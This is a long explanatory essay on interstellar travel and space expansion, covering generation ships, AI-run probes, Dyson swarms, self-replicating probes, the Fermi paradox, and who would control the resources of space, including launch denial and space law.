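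Other trials went better than Biosphere 2. The crew of the Soviet BIOS project at Krasnoyarsk regenerated their air and most of their water but brought in part of their food, so Centauri Dreams seems too generous in crediting the project with 180 days of full closure. In China, volunteers took turns living in a sealed habitat called Yuegong-1 for about a year, ending in 2018, and its operators reported recycling about 98% of the material. But a starship that lost the other 2% would have to carry about 20,000 tonnes of supplies, a fifth of its assumed mass. The voyage would also last 200 times as long as the longest of these trials, and slow problems, such as a trace element building up in the soil, might not appear in a year or two.

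### Repairs and social stability

A ship that carries 100,000 people has so many parts that some are always failing. Hein and colleagues report a model in which the crew must replace one part every 20 seconds to have an 85% chance of completing the voyage, and three parts every second for a 99.99% chance. They conclude that people could not keep up and that the ship would need an automated system run by advanced AI. The slower rate might be manageable, since it comes to one replacement a day for every 23 people, but the faster rate is nearly three a day for each person, including children.

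If Hein and colleagues are right, a generation ship depends on almost the same technology as an uncrewed one. Engineers who could build machines that can maintain a starship for centuries could send those machines first.

There is much less evidence about social stability. The Chrysalis team would have three or four generations live in sealed habitats in Antarctica before launch, speaking a new artificial language, to select suitable people and create a strong group identity. Centauri Dreams finds the plan almost totalitarian and doubts that many people would spend their lives in Antarctica so that their descendants could board a ship. WFP Extreme, the second-placed team, instead assumed that no plan could foresee every situation and tried to give later generations the freedom to solve their own problems. The third-placed team expected deep ideological divisions by the end of the voyage.

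Hein and colleagues expect life aboard to feel ordinary, with people born on the ship growing up in a small town and seldom thinking of themselves as a crew on a mission. They may be right about daily life, but the town would also have to preserve every skill it needed, including those that only the last generation would use, such as landing. *World ships* lists the population needed to pass on these skills as unknown. Broadcasts from Earth would help, but people near Proxima would wait eight and a half years for the answer to a question.

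### Committing people who are not yet born

Only the first crew could agree to the voyage. A reader of Centauri Dreams who had served on a warship asked what would happen if the crew's descendants wanted no part of it. He wrote that he loved being at sea but would have mutinied if told he would spend his life there. A dissatisfied generation could not turn back either. A ship with enough fuel to stop once would need three times that change in speed to get home, because it would have to stop, accelerate towards the Sun and stop again.

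One defence of multi-generation voyages is that nobody chooses where to be born. Parents have always taken children to remote islands and poor farms, and we do not usually say that the parents wronged them. But a child on an island can hope to leave, whereas a ship's planners would deliberately create a place with no exit. They would also need the child to do particular work and follow rules about having children.

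A subtler defence uses what philosophers call the non-identity problem. If the ship had stayed at home, different couples would have met and different children would have been born. The people on board owe their existence to the voyage, so if their lives are worth living, it is hard to say the voyage made them worse off. This answers the charge that the planners harmed particular people, but it does not show that they acted well, because they could have waited and given other people safer and freer lives.

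The objection is strongest against a small ship, where everyone's survival depends on obedience. A ship with several communities and spare room would give its inhabitants more choices, but it would be heavier and need more energy. Committing 17 generations to a voyage would also be harder to defend if a faster ship was likely to overtake them.

### When waiting pays

Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, worked out when travellers should leave if ships keep getting faster. He calls their dilemma the incentive trap, because each generation has a reason to wait for the next one's engines and so nobody may ever leave. Suppose the journey would take τ₀ years at today's speed and speeds double every h years. A traveller who waits t years before leaving will arrive, counting from today, after

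T = t + τ₀ / 2^(t/h)

If travel speeds double at a steady rate, each year of waiting at first saves more than a year of travel, and later saves less. Travellers arrive earliest if they leave when the voyage would take h / ln 2, or about 1.44 times the doubling time h. Kennedy's example is Barnard's Star, six light years away. The journey takes 12,000 years at 150 km per second, and he assumes that speeds double every century.

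| Years until departure | Length of voyage in years | Years until arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 300 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| 500 | 375 | 875 |
| 638 | 144 | 782 |
| 800 | 47 | 847 |

This agrees closely with Kennedy's own figures, which Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes as a wait of about 635 years and a voyage of 145 years. Kennedy's growth rate of 1.4% a year fits a doubling of speed every century if it refers to energy, because speed grows with the square root of energy.

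Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, found much faster progress, with top speeds doubling about every 15 years from a steam locomotive of 1804 to Voyager 1. At that rate, waiting for a faster craft is pointless once a journey takes less than about 22 years. But the trend has not held for spacecraft leaving the Solar System. None has matched Voyager 1, which reached its present speed in 1980, though three more doublings since then would have produced a craft eight times as fast.

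By the formula, leaving at once on the 424-year voyage to Proxima gets a crew there soonest only if speeds take more than about 294 years to double. If speeds doubled every century, a crew that waited 156 years would arrive 124 years before one that left at once. If they doubled every 15 years, a crew that waited 64 years would arrive 338 years earlier. A generation ship therefore makes sense mainly to people who think propulsion has almost stopped improving, or who want to leave for some reason other than arriving first.

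The formula assumes that engines improve even while nobody uses them. Several readers of Centauri Dreams objected that engineers learn to build fast ships by building slow ones. Engineers could get that practice by building uncrewed probes, and if a later probe overtook an earlier one, only money would be lost.

### Sleeping crews and frozen embryos

Suspended animation would let the people who set out live to arrive. It would save most of the food and living space, and would not commit unborn people to the voyage. According to Hein and colleagues, however, the longest suspension achieved by 2020 was less than an hour, and a crew might have to wake at intervals. Radiation damage would also build up throughout the voyage, because a suspended body would not repair itself. Hein and colleagues rank sleeper ships as the least safe of five ways of sending people, below even generation ships.

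A ship could instead carry frozen embryos, which machines would gestate and raise after arrival. Storage is the most promising part, as a child born in 2025 came from an embryo frozen for about 30 years. Artificial pregnancy is much further off. Artificial wombs have kept premature lambs alive for about four weeks, but no mammal has developed from embryo to birth outside a body. Hein and colleagues still rank the embryo ship first for technical maturity, which seems too favourable. They rank it last for passing on knowledge, since the first generation would have no human adults to learn from.

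The ethical problem would also remain in a different form. Fewer people would have their lives decided for them, but the first children would grow up without parents, in a place where nobody had lived before. If the machines proved poor guardians, nobody could intervene.

### Probes run by AI

Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, sort uncrewed missions into four types according to what the AI has to do.

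- An Explorer carries out a scientific programme that people defined before launch, and can make spare parts from a known list.
- A Philosopher devises its own research when it meets something unexpected. It can use some local material, perhaps to build smaller probes or copies of itself.
- A Founder uses local resources on a large scale, for example to build a habitat for people who will come later or for children raised from embryos.
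- An Ambassador can handle a first meeting with an alien intelligence on humanity's behalf.

Even an Explorer would need more independence than any present spacecraft has. A Mars rover can stop and wait for advice, but a probe at Alpha Centauri, the group of three stars that includes Proxima, would wait more than eight years for a reply. It would have to correct its course, diagnose its own faults, enter orbit in a system with two bright stars and decide which of its smaller probes could report first. A 3D printer and a stock of material would give it more options but also more ways to fail. In one of Hein and Baxter's examples, the probe builds itself a larger telescope, which shifts its centre of mass. As a result, it burns more fuel and stops working sooner.

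They express the difference between the types with a measure of general intelligence:

Π = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(μ, g)

The sum covers every environment μ and every goal g. The weight ν is how likely the environment is, γ is how important the goal is there, and V is how well the AI is expected to do. For an Explorer, Π falls towards zero as its surroundings become less like the Solar System. This follows from the assumption that a trained system achieves almost nothing outside its training data. That assumption was fair for much deep learning in 2018, but AI models can now work on many problems that were not in their training data, so the step from Explorer to Philosopher looks smaller than it did.

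The Founder is the type that could settle another star, and its greatest difficulty is probably manufacturing. A lunar factory could import its chips, but a delivery to a factory at Proxima would take more than four centuries at 1% of light speed. The factory would have to make every part itself or bring enough parts to last until it could. Its seed would weigh far more than the one-tonne probe in the energy example. The lunar seed in NASA's 1980 design weighed 100 tonnes, and Hein and Baxter expect a spacecraft with the computing power of a human brain to weigh dozens to hundreds of tonnes in the 2050s. Even at 100 tonnes, the mission would need only a thousandth of the generation ship's energy.

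### What a machine crew would still face

The table compares the four ways of reaching another star.

| Difficulty | Generation ship | Sleeping crew | Frozen embryos | AI probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and air during the voyage | For everyone | For those awake | None | None |
| Enough people to avoid inbreeding | Throughout | On arrival | On arrival | None |
| People committed before birth | Every later generation | None during the voyage | First generation on arrival | None |
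| Repairs for centuries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slowing down | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A probe may need repairs during its voyage even if each of its parts is very reliable. If it has 1,000 essential parts and each has a 99.9% chance of lasting the voyage, the chance that all of them last is 0.999^1000, or only 37%. Voyager 1 has sent back data for almost half a century and is the best evidence that electronics can survive in deep space. But when one of its memory chips failed, engineers on Earth had to move the affected software elsewhere in its memory to restore its data in 2024. Its power is also fading. After 424 years, the kind of plutonium it uses would give off less than 4% of its original heat, so an interstellar probe would need a longer-lasting power source.

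Machines have one advantage over people here, because their owners can accept losing some. Few people would board a ship with a 37% chance of arriving in working order, but five probes with that chance each would give a 90% chance that at least one did, provided that they did not share a hidden fault.

Slowing down is necessary for any mission that intends to build something. A rocket's mass at departure, divided by its mass when the engine finally stops, is

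e^(Δv/u)

where Δv is the total change in speed and u is the speed of the exhaust. If the exhaust leaves at 1% of light speed, a ship needs 2.7 times its final mass to reach that speed, and 7.4 times to reach it and later stop. A 100-tonne seed would then set out at 740 tonnes, and a 100,000-tonne crewed ship at 740,000. Some designers would save fuel by braking with an electric or magnetic sail, which pushes against the thin gas around and between the stars, but nobody has tested one at anything like these speeds.

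The fastest proposed probes avoid the problem by not stopping. A beam from the Solar System could drive a small sail to Proxima in 20 years, according to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Flight* (2025). At a fifth of the speed of light, the sail would cover the distance between Earth and the Sun in about 42 minutes, and it would soon leave Proxima behind. It could send back pictures but not start a factory. Unless engineers find a way to stop machines travelling that fast, those sent to settle Proxima would probably also spend centuries on the way.

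## How much energy and matter expansion could reach, and how soon

Reaching even the nearest star would take centuries, so for a long time a growing industry would have only the Solar System to draw on. The Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, and the planets and asteroids contain enough material to build collectors for most of it. An industry that kept doubling would also need to move off Earth fairly soon, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, which would warm the planet.

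### Waste heat on Earth

Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, according to Ellery. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, roughly 70% of what reaches it. Six doublings would multiply human energy use by 64, to 1.3 × 10^15 watts, and the waste heat would equal about 1% of the absorbed sunlight. That heat would average 2.5 watts per square metre over the whole planet, roughly the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air since the Industrial Revolution.

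An industry that doubled every year would reach that level in six years, and one that doubled every five years would take 30. After fewer than seven more doublings, the waste heat would equal the sunlight Earth absorbs. Earth would then warm by roughly 50°C, not counting the further warming from extra water vapour in the air.

Solar panels on the ground mostly avoid this problem, because the sunlight they use would have warmed the ground anyway, but room for them would soon run out. Covering a tenth of the planet with 20%-efficient panels would supply about 100 times present energy use, which allows fewer than seven doublings. More efficient machines would also help only briefly, since halving the energy needed for each product allows just one more doubling of output. An owner who wanted both continued growth and a habitable Earth would therefore have good reason to move heavy industry into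 space.

### The Sun's output and the material around it

The Sun's output is 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and a thousandth of that would be 19 billion times what humanity uses. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors. The practical version is a Dyson swarm, in which many collectors orbit a star and together capture a substantial share of its light. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) uses the name "Dyson limit" for the moment when demand for energy equals the Sun's whole output. Energy use would reach that limit after only 44 doublings from its present level.

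The mass of a swarm depends almost entirely on how thin the collectors are. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) gives a minimum of 0.8 grams per square metre, because sunlight would push anything lighter away from the Sun. A complete swarm of such collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun would weigh about 2 × 10^20 kg. Dyson's original version would have needed about as much mass as Jupiter, roughly ten million times more.

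The last column below shows how much material each source could provide per square metre of a complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, if all of it were usable.

| Source | Mass | Material per square metre |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10^21 kg | 57 g |
| Moon | 7.3 × 10^22 kg | 1.7 kg |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10^23 kg | 7.8 kg |

The asteroid belt alone could supply about 70 times the minimum, or 57 grams per square metre. That is still lighter than office paper, and it would have to include steering, wiring and equipment to turn light into electricity. For ordinary uses, the belt would last 24 million years at the rate people now dig up material, about 100 billion tonnes a year.

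*Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (Jensen, 2023) simulates robots turning one asteroid into a space station. A single rocket delivers a base station, four robots and several thousand circuit boards. The robots build more robots, along with simple mechanical tools that need only 18th- and 19th-century technology. After 12 years there are 3,000 robots and over 23,500 other pieces of equipment, and the asteroid has become the frame of a rotating station almost 5 km across, with room for more than 700,000 people. Because each robot needs circuit boards from Earth, the number of robots doubles fewer than ten times, and using more of the 150 million asteroids over 100 metres wide would require further deliveries.

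### Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury

The best-known plan for a Dyson swarm is in *Eternity in six hours*, by the Oxford researchers Armstrong and Sandberg (2013). They studied how easily a civilisation could spread to other galaxies, and the swarm would supply the energy to launch the probes. They call their method exploratory engineering, the study of machines that nobody can build yet but that known physics allows. They assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce any process found in nature, including self-replication and intelligence, and that machines can take over any task people can perform.

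The plan repeats one cycle:

1. Machines on Mercury set up one square kilometre of solar panels.
2. They use the power to dig up rock and throw it into space with electromagnetic launchers. Lifting a kilogram takes about nine megajoules, and a tenth of the power is available for this. The rest goes into processing the material or is lost.
3. Factories turn half of the rock into collectors and place them in orbit around the Sun. This takes five years.
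4. The new collectors send power back to Mercury, where a third of the solar energy they catch is available to the miners.
5. The miners use it to lift more rock.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the machines would take Mercury apart in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. The final collectors would need another five years to reach their orbits.

The swarm doubles much faster than the five-year construction delay in step 3 might suggest. A square metre of collector at Mercury's distance delivers about 3 kilowatts to the miners. A tenth of this lifts roughly a tonne of rock a year, and half a tonne of usable material is enough for more than 100 square metres of new collector. Each collector therefore powers the mining of material for many more before the first of them is finished. The equation for construction delays, g = r × e^(−gL), gives a doubling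 time of about eight months if r is 136 and L is five years. At that rate the swarm grows 64-fold in four years, so about 98% of the mining happens in the final four years.

The same equation is based on steady growth from the start, so it gives 39 years for the original plan, compared with the 36 years that Armstrong and Sandberg's figures imply.

| Assumptions | Doubling time | Time to complete the swarm |
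|---|---|---|
| Collectors take 1 year to make and place | 2 months | 11 years |
| 5 years, as in the plan | 8 months | 39 years |
| 10 years | 15 months | 69 years |
| 20 years | 2.3 years | 125 years |
| 5 years, but everything takes 10 times the energy | 13 months | 62 years |
| 5 years, but everything takes 100 times the energy | 2.3 years | 127 years |

Even a hundredfold error in the energy needed would lengthen the project to only a little over a century, so Armstrong and Sandberg are right that the details make little difference as long as the cycle works. It is harder to establish whether the cycle would keep working through the 55 doublings between one square kilometre and a complete swarm.

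### Refining, heat and scarce parts

The plan allows a reasonable amount of energy for refining. About 160 megajoules remain after lifting for each kilogram of finished collector, while making a kilogram of steel from ore on Earth takes roughly 20. This is ample for iron mirrors, but very pure silicon for solar cells would probably need more.

But the plan leaves out the mass of the refineries. The factory NASA designed in 1980 would have processed about 45 times its own mass of soil each year. If the machines at Mercury could process 100 times their own mass each year, they would have to weigh about 2.5 × 10^21 kg to remove the last half of the planet in eight months. That is slightly more than the whole asteroid belt. Other machines would have to build this equipment first, and its doubling time could easily be longer than that of the collectors.

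Heat is a more serious objection. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, by the pseudonymous blogger thequantummilkman, points out that towards the end a large part of the Sun's output would go to one small planet. If all of it turned into heat there, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. Rock melts at around 2,000 kelvin, and the most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000.

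The temperature the machines can tolerate therefore limits how fast they can work. If half of the power went into lifting rock and the other half became heat, taking Mercury apart would need about 53 years at 4,000 kelvin, 850 years at 2,000 and 13,600 years at 1,000. Armstrong and Sandberg instead assume that only a tenth of the power lifts rock. If the remaining nine-tenths all became heat on the surface, the 850 years at 2,000 kelvin would grow to more than 7,000.

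This rules out removing the whole planet in 31 years, but it does not rule out a Dyson swarm. thequantummilkman also asks whether the collectors could be much lighter. At a hundredth of the planned weight, they would be about half as heavy as office paper of the same area, and the miners would need only 1% of Mercury. On the more favourable assumption about heat, lifting that much would take about 14 years at 2,000 kelvin, or 230 years at 1,000. The miners could instead use the asteroids, which are spread out and can shed heat more easily, although sunlight in the belt is only about a fiftieth as strong as at Mercury.

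Scarce parts could stop the growth much earlier. If every 1,000 square metres of collector needed one gram of computer chips, a complete swarm would need 42 trillion tonnes of them. Earth could not supply that, so the factories would have to make their own chips, which is the hardest part of closure. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that Mercury might lack some necessary elements and that the machines might have to mine elsewhere. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, still treats the swarm as a speculative research setting. It notes that better planning can make limited supplies last longer but "cannot replace missing materials or tools".

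A finished swarm would also need permanent control. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, found that after the builders of a large swarm disappear, its parts collide and the fragments cause further collisions. According to *Dust to Dust* (2026), a complete swarm whose parts had drifted onto random orbits would destroy itself immediately. A long failure of the control system could therefore destroy the swarm.

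Armstrong and Sandberg thought in 2013 that a major government could already set up a small mine on Mercury, at great expense. No spacecraft has yet made a controlled landing there, and the next mission, the European and Japanese BepiColombo, is due to enter orbit in November 2026. Armstrong and Sandberg's 31 years begin only once machines that can copy themselves are working on the planet. From that point, an estimate of "a few decades" for a swarm seems reasonable if the collectors are thin and the factories can make every part, but it doesn't include the time engineers will need to get such machines working there.

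### Probes to other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg would use the completed swarm to launch self-replicating probes, uncrewed spacecraft that build copies of themselves at their destination and send those copies onward. Launchers in the Solar System would accelerate the probes, so they would need to carry fuel only for stopping.

"Eternity in Six Hours" (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) assumes that the part of a probe that copies itself could weigh 30 grams. An acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into a large structure that makes more acorns, and a few grams of material that stores information as densely as DNA could hold all the instructions. The paper's upper limit is 500 tonnes, based on a probe that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980.

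| | Fission rocket | Fusion rocket | Antimatter rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Launch mass with a 30-gram replicator | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Swarm's full output needed, 30-gram replicator | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
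| Swarm's full output needed, 500-tonne replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

Reaching each galaxy with the fastest probes would take forty copies, because at 99% of light speed a dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe. Galaxies beyond a certain distance are out of reach at any speed because the expansion of the universe carries them away too quickly.

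Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. With ten times as much large dust, probes would have trouble getting beyond the nearest group of galaxies. The 30-gram replicator seems at least as doubtful. An acorn grows in soil, air and water that already contain what it needs, while a probe would have to build an industry that makes chips and rockets from bare rock. But the argument still holds with 500-tonne replicators, because the launches would take a few thousand years of the swarm's output, which is very little compared with the billions of years the probes would travel.

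### How fast probes could cross our galaxy

Exponential growth cannot continue for long between the stars. The number of stars within X light years of the Sun grows roughly with X³, so for a civilisation's energy supply to grow at a rate g per year, its frontier must move outwards at gX/3 light years per year. This reaches the speed of light when X = 3/g, a distance that *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* calls the "Asimov limit". The limit is 100 light years from the Sun for growth of 3% a year, and 4.3 light years, about the distance to Proxima, for an industry that doubles every year. Annual doubling would therefore end once the industry used all of the Sun's output, even with the best possible starships.

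After that, the pace depends on travel and copying. If probes cross a galaxy of width D in hops of length d, travelling at speed v and stopping for τ years to make copies, they need

T = (D / d) × (d / v + τ)

The table shows the time to cross the Milky Way, about 100,000 light years wide, in hops of ten light years. Freitas estimated that his probe would take 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it would gather fuel slowly.

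| Speed | Travel time per hop | Crossing time if copying takes 500 years | Crossing time if copying takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1's speed | 176,000 years | 1.8 billion years | 1.8 billion years |
| 1% of light speed | 1,000 years | 15 million years | 10 million years |
| 10% of light speed | 100 years | 6 million years | 1.1 million years |

Copying time matters only for fast probes that make many stops. Armstrong and Sandberg would avoid most of the stops by having the first few replicators build swarms and launch probes directly at every star, so two or three generations would be enough. They also cite a 1981 estimate by William Newman and Carl Sagan that starships much slower than light would take 50 million to a billion years to settle the galaxy. All these times are short compared with the galaxy's age of about ten billion years.

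### Why nobody has seen such probes

If crossing the galaxy is this quick, an older civilisation could have done it long before humans existed. The physicist Frank Tipler argued in 1980 that any civilisation somewhat more advanced than ours would build self-replicating probes, and that these would have reached the Solar System by now. Since we see none, he concluded that no such civilisation exists in the galaxy.

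Sagan and Newman replied in 1983 that Tipler's probes would be far too dangerous to build because, left to multiply, they would consume much of the galaxy's matter. They concluded that a sensible civilisation would never make such probes and would destroy any it found.

The reply holds only if every civilisation makes the same choice. If N earlier civilisations each had a chance p of sending probes, the chance that none did is (1 − p)^N. With p at 5%, that is 95% for a single civilisation but only 0.6% for 100. Armstrong and Sandberg add that a civilisation contains many groups, and that one group wishing to explore or escape would be enough. They also count 2.6 million galaxies from which probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us. Engineers might also be able to avoid the danger Sagan and Newman describe by designing probes that stop after making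 a fixed number of copies.

*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) offers a different explanation, that intelligent civilisations cannot sustain exponential growth and either slow down or collapse. This explains the absence of Dyson swarms better than the absence of probes, because a civilisation with a stable economy could still build a few probes, and a limit of one or two per star would keep their total mass very small.

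Astronomers have looked for swarms by searching for their infrared waste heat and have found none. These searches would miss swarms that had broken up, so *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* proposes looking for microscopic debris from other civilisations in lunar soil. Examining one cubic metre of soil could place fairly strong limits on past swarms as heavy as Jupiter, but would reveal almost nothing about the thinnest ones.

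The silence is also weaker evidence about probes than Tipler assumed, because hardly anyone has looked for them nearby. Ellery would focus a search on the Moon, because he thinks traces of mining on asteroids would be hard to distinguish from natural processes. A probe that built a nuclear reactor there would have left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium-144 and barium-137, two stable products of fission. He also suggests that a probe might have buried a gift among useful ores in exchange for what it took, perhaps a machine that can build other machines. The isotope search is the better idea, because it relies on physics rather than on an assumption that aliens would trade fairly. Finding nothing would prove little until surveys had covered much of the surface, because a reactor site could be very small.

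The reason we have seen no alien probes matters for humanity's own prospects. If intelligent life is extremely rare, their absence is no reason to doubt that self-replicating machines can work. If civilisations are common, something must be stopping them from spreading, possibly that machines cannot copy themselves reliably over such distances and times. Armstrong and Sandberg find this unlikely, because the same barrier would have to stop every species and every technology. Since nobody knows how common civilisations are, the absence of alien probes should only modestly reduce confidence that self-replicating probes are possible.

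## Who would control the resources of space, and what would reach people on Earth

Even a small part of the Sun's energy output would far exceed what humanity uses today, but people on Earth might not share in the benefits. Suppose one company's factories in space grow until they produce 99 times as much as the whole economy of Earth. If the company keeps everything it makes, people on Earth have as much as before, but their share of total output falls to 1%. They could even become poorer, because the company's owners could outbid them for things that remain scarce, such as land in pleasant places.

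During earlier industrial growth, owners needed workers, who could bargain, strike and vote for a share of the gains. A self-sufficient machine economy needs no workers. Governments could still tax its owners while they were able to enforce payment, but this would become harder once the owners had far more energy and equipment than the governments did. How widely people share the resources may therefore depend on how many of them have some control when the growth begins.

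### How a short lead could become a large one

If two industries both double every T years and one starts L years before the other, the first stays 2^(L/T) times as large as the second for as long as both keep growing.

| Lead | Doubling every 8 months | Every year | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.8 times | 2 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 years | 64 times | 16 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 years | 32,768 times | 1,024 times | 4 times |

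Growth stops when the two industries have used up all the unclaimed material, and a leader 64 times as large as its rival would then hold 98% of it. The argument depends heavily on fast copying. If each industry took five years to double, a rival four years behind would still end up with more than a third of the material.

By one estimate, a rival building a Dyson swarm would need about 80 times the leader's initial investment to catch up after four years, and about 150 times after five. If the leader began with $500 million, the rival would need $40 billion after four years. That is less than half of what the United States had spent on its Artemis programme by early 2026, so a large government could still afford it. After ten years, at the eight-month doubling time in the table, the rival would need about $16 trillion. Even then it might not catch up, because the leader would keep growing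 while the rival built and launched its equipment.

The estimate comes from an account that divides the contest for the long-term future into three stages. In the first, somebody might gain control of Earth through AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, the contest moves to the Solar System, where the owner of a Dyson swarm would have nearly all the energy. It reaches the rest of the galaxy only if several owners end up sharing the Sun. The account attributes about 70% of the outcome to the first stage, 30% to the second and almost nothing to the third. These are one person's guesses, but there is a good reason for the low figure for the third stage, since whoever had a partial swarm could launch faster probes than anyone else and interfere with rivals' launches.

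Sharing the Sun's light might also be unstable. An owner could put collectors closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's. The others would have to move theirs closer still, until the collectors overheated, and the owner of the most heat-resistant design would win. Rivals might have little time to react, because a swarm that catches a thousandth of the Sun's light is ten doublings from catching all of it. If it doubled every eight months, that would take less than seven years.

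Critics of this account doubt that rivals would start years apart. Machines that could build an industry in space could also build one on Earth, and every power that had them would hurry to use them. A long gap would require one government to watch another's economy double repeatedly and do nothing. This objection is a good one for governments that have the technology, though a weaker government might still get ahead by putting all its resources into space while stronger ones concentrated on Earth.

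Growth on Earth might also decide the contest before expansion into space does. Energy use on Earth could double about six times before waste heat seriously affected the climate. If only one country grew this much, it would use 64 times as much energy as before.

Secret construction is the least plausible part of the argument. Thin collectors would be hard to see from Earth if they were edge-on or on the far side of the Sun, and a company could say they were the power supply for a mine. But the mining and manufacturing equipment doesn't exist yet, and developing it might take a research programme larger than Apollo, which would be very hard to keep secret. Even the proponent of the three stages gives concealment only about a 20% chance of working, and then only for a short time.

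### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether a country could come to dominate simply by growing, without attacking anyone. At an equal and constant growth rate it could not, because the ratio between two economies would never change. But if machines can make more workers, larger economies might grow faster than smaller ones. The essay models this with

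Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size and k is the same for everyone. Take two countries, one twice as large as the other. By the time the larger has grown fivefold, it is six times the size of the smaller. By the time it has grown 50-fold, it is 51 times the size.

Trade changes the calculation, since countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or alliance would need to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks this is plausible for whoever leads in AI, and notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

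Copying is a harder obstacle for a leading country, because it has to invent each technology while others can buy a robot and take it apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and American AI companies would compete to sell their services there. German firms, for example, might use American AI to build self-replicating robots in Germany. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. That effort would make the leading country's citizens poorer at first, and many would object.

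Space matters in this argument mainly because it could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country reaches 90% of world output through better technology. Once it runs out of things to invent, other countries catch up and its share falls. But if it has already taken 90% of the Solar System's resources, it keeps them after losing its technological lead. Its share of space resources might even exceed its share of world output, but only if moving first brings a further advantage, and Forethought leaves open whether it does. In the table above, for example, a country with 60% of world output that started four years early could take much more than 60% of the asteroids.

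The essay also considers a single company with $1 trillion of equipment. If that equipment doubled every month, the company could pass the rest of the world's $400 trillion in nine months. But Forethought expects physical equipment to take about a year to double at first, and at that rate the same growth would take nine years. That would give governments ample time to step in if they wanted to.

### Blocking the way into space

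A leader might not need to grow faster than its rivals if it could stop them from reaching space. In a podcast that Forethought released in November 2026, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying, and whether the country could use that lead to keep rivals out of space. Golden Dome, the American missile defence plan, includes interceptors in orbit, and a weapon that can hit a missile during its ascent could probably hit a rocket carrying a factory. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking the interceptors, firing lasers at them from the ground or attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it, but later governments might be less restrained.

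RAND's *Blind Spot Indicators for Space* gives China about a 20% chance of passing the United States in annual launches by 2030. This is consistent with the 99% figure, because a few very large rockets can carry more than many small ones. Still, rivals can copy the leader's launch capacity, since they could see from its success what to build. The advantage would matter most in the first years. Once an industry made its own equipment from asteroids, it would no longer need many launches, though every latecomer would still have to launch its seed.

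Someone could also try to close space to everybody by filling Earth's orbit with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) finds this much less effective than it sounds, because a rocket bound for deep space passes through the debris in about eight minutes, while a satellite stays in it for years. At present, a collision would end the mission of roughly one launch in two million. If a severe chain of accidental collisions made orbit 500,000 times more dangerous, 78% of launches would still get through, and each successful launch would cost about 28% more.

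A deliberate release of very fine debris would be worse, especially if the country responsible already had a self-sustaining base beyond Earth. But other countries could shield their rockets, and nobody could put thousands of tonnes of grit into orbit quickly or in secret. The debris would do far more harm to satellites, including those that countries use to check arms control agreements, than to launches. The note is rough by its own description, and its model assumes the debris is spread evenly, but the result has a wide margin for error.

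### What the law says about owning it

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the basis of space law. It lets every state explore and use space with "due regard" for the interests of others, according to the lawyers' course notes *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*. It also forbids national claims to territory, so no state can own the Moon or any part of it. The treaty does not mention ownership of ore mined there.

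According to *Star Wars*, an essay from the British think tank Common Wealth, people until recently read the Outer Space Treaty as barring private ownership of both land and resources, because private property depends on a state to guarantee it. The United States' Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 instead entitles American citizens to own, use and sell the resources they extract in space, while disclaiming American sovereignty over the places the resources come from. Lawyers often compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the water.

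The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven partners signed in 2020 and dozens of countries have joined since, likewise state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They provide for "safety zones" around a site, where others should coordinate their activities to avoid harmful interference. The Accords are not binding, and China and Russia have declined to sign and are planning their own lunar base, as The Space Review notes. *One Small Step* (Cutie, Aravindan and Norlen, 2023) adds that the Accords do little to settle disputes between scientists and miners over ice in the Moon's polar craters. Ice and nearly constant sunlight occur together in only a few places there, so the first arrival could gain a great deal without claiming any territory.

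The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind and requires an international system for sharing the benefits of mining once it becomes feasible. Fewer than 20 countries belong to the agreement, and the United States, Russia and China do not.

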